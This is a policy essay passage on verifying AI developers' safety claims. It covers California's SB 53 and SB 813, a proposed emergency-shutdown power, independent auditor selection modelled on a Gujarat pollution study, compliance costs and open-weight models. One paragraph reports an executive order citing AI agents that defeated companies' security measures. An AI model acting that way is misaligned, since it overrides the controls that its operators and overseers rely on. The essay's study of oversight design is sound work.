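Senate Bill 53 relies heavily on developers' honesty. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Large developers do have to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law also forbids materially false statements about those risks, but the state can enforce this only if its officials can recognise a false statement.

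METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, to cover one company and one kind of risk. As a rough estimate, a regulator that did the same for five companies and four kinds of risk, twice a year, would need about 1,100 person-weeks a year, or 25 full-time people. A state the size of California can afford that, but recruiting them will be harder because AI companies pay far more for the same skills.

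California has instead begun to create a market for private safety checks. Senate Bill 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up state-approved organisations that can verify a developer's safety work (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Developers don't have to use them, but a completed check counts as relevant evidence if someone later sues. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029 but doesn't require developers to hire one. The Illinois audits will be compulsory, but they test a developer against its own framework.

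Newsom now wants to go much further. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited AI agents defeating companies' security measures and apparent attempts to create biological weapons with AI products. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and expand incident reporting. It would also be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap AI systems that build their own successors. Newsom had asked for empirical evidence in 2024, some of which he had now seen, and it came from incidents that his own law did not require anyone to report.

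The recommendations are not yet law, and the power to shut down or cap a system most needs a trigger written in advance. The dispute over whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress shows that the trigger must also specify how progress is measured and who judges it. A workable rule might require a developer to accept resident auditors if two evaluators, at least one of them chosen by the state, each estimate that AI has doubled the developer's rate of progress over six months. The power would expire after three years unless the legislature renewed it on the basis of a published evaluation. The trigger would take the decision away from the company, and the expiry date would give the legislature a deadline for reviewing the results.

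### Secrecy, formality and cost

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence, such as working jailbreaks, secret. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because the material could help competitors, and people who fear a race between AI companies should take that reason seriously. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason.

Regulators can protect sensitive evidence by giving different readers different versions of it. The evaluator and the state would see everything, while the public would get the conclusions and a list of what is missing, as in METR's table. A second evaluator with the same access would make the public conclusions more credible, especially where the evidence has several interpretations. The public would still have to trust people it can't check, and the state would have to keep secrets that foreign governments would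 like to steal.

Testing can also become a formality. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to find nothing wrong. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

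Illinois could copy this before its audits begin in 2028 by collecting a fee from each developer and choosing the auditor itself. Pollution is easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model, since two people with the same instrument should get the same reading. But an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, and New York's hiring audits failed partly on checks that simple.

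Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for smaller ones. If each evaluator costs $400,000 a year, an assessment the size of METR's takes about $210,000 of staff time. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, the threshold for California's heaviest duties, and 21% for a start-up that earns $1 million. The revenue threshold sensibly protects small companies, but it also exempts those with dangerous models from those duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A one-page standard form listing the developer's name, computing power, tests and incidents would extend some of that transparency to small developers at little cost.

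Developers of open-weight models, whatever their size, have no logs of the copies that other people run, so they can't comply with every rule on the list. The state could accept download counts as a poor substitute, or exempt these developers and lose information about the models that nobody can withdraw. It could also require more testing before release, when the developer still has the only copy. More testing is the best option because it collects evidence while someone can still act on it, but it raises costs most for the academics and small companies that rely on open release.
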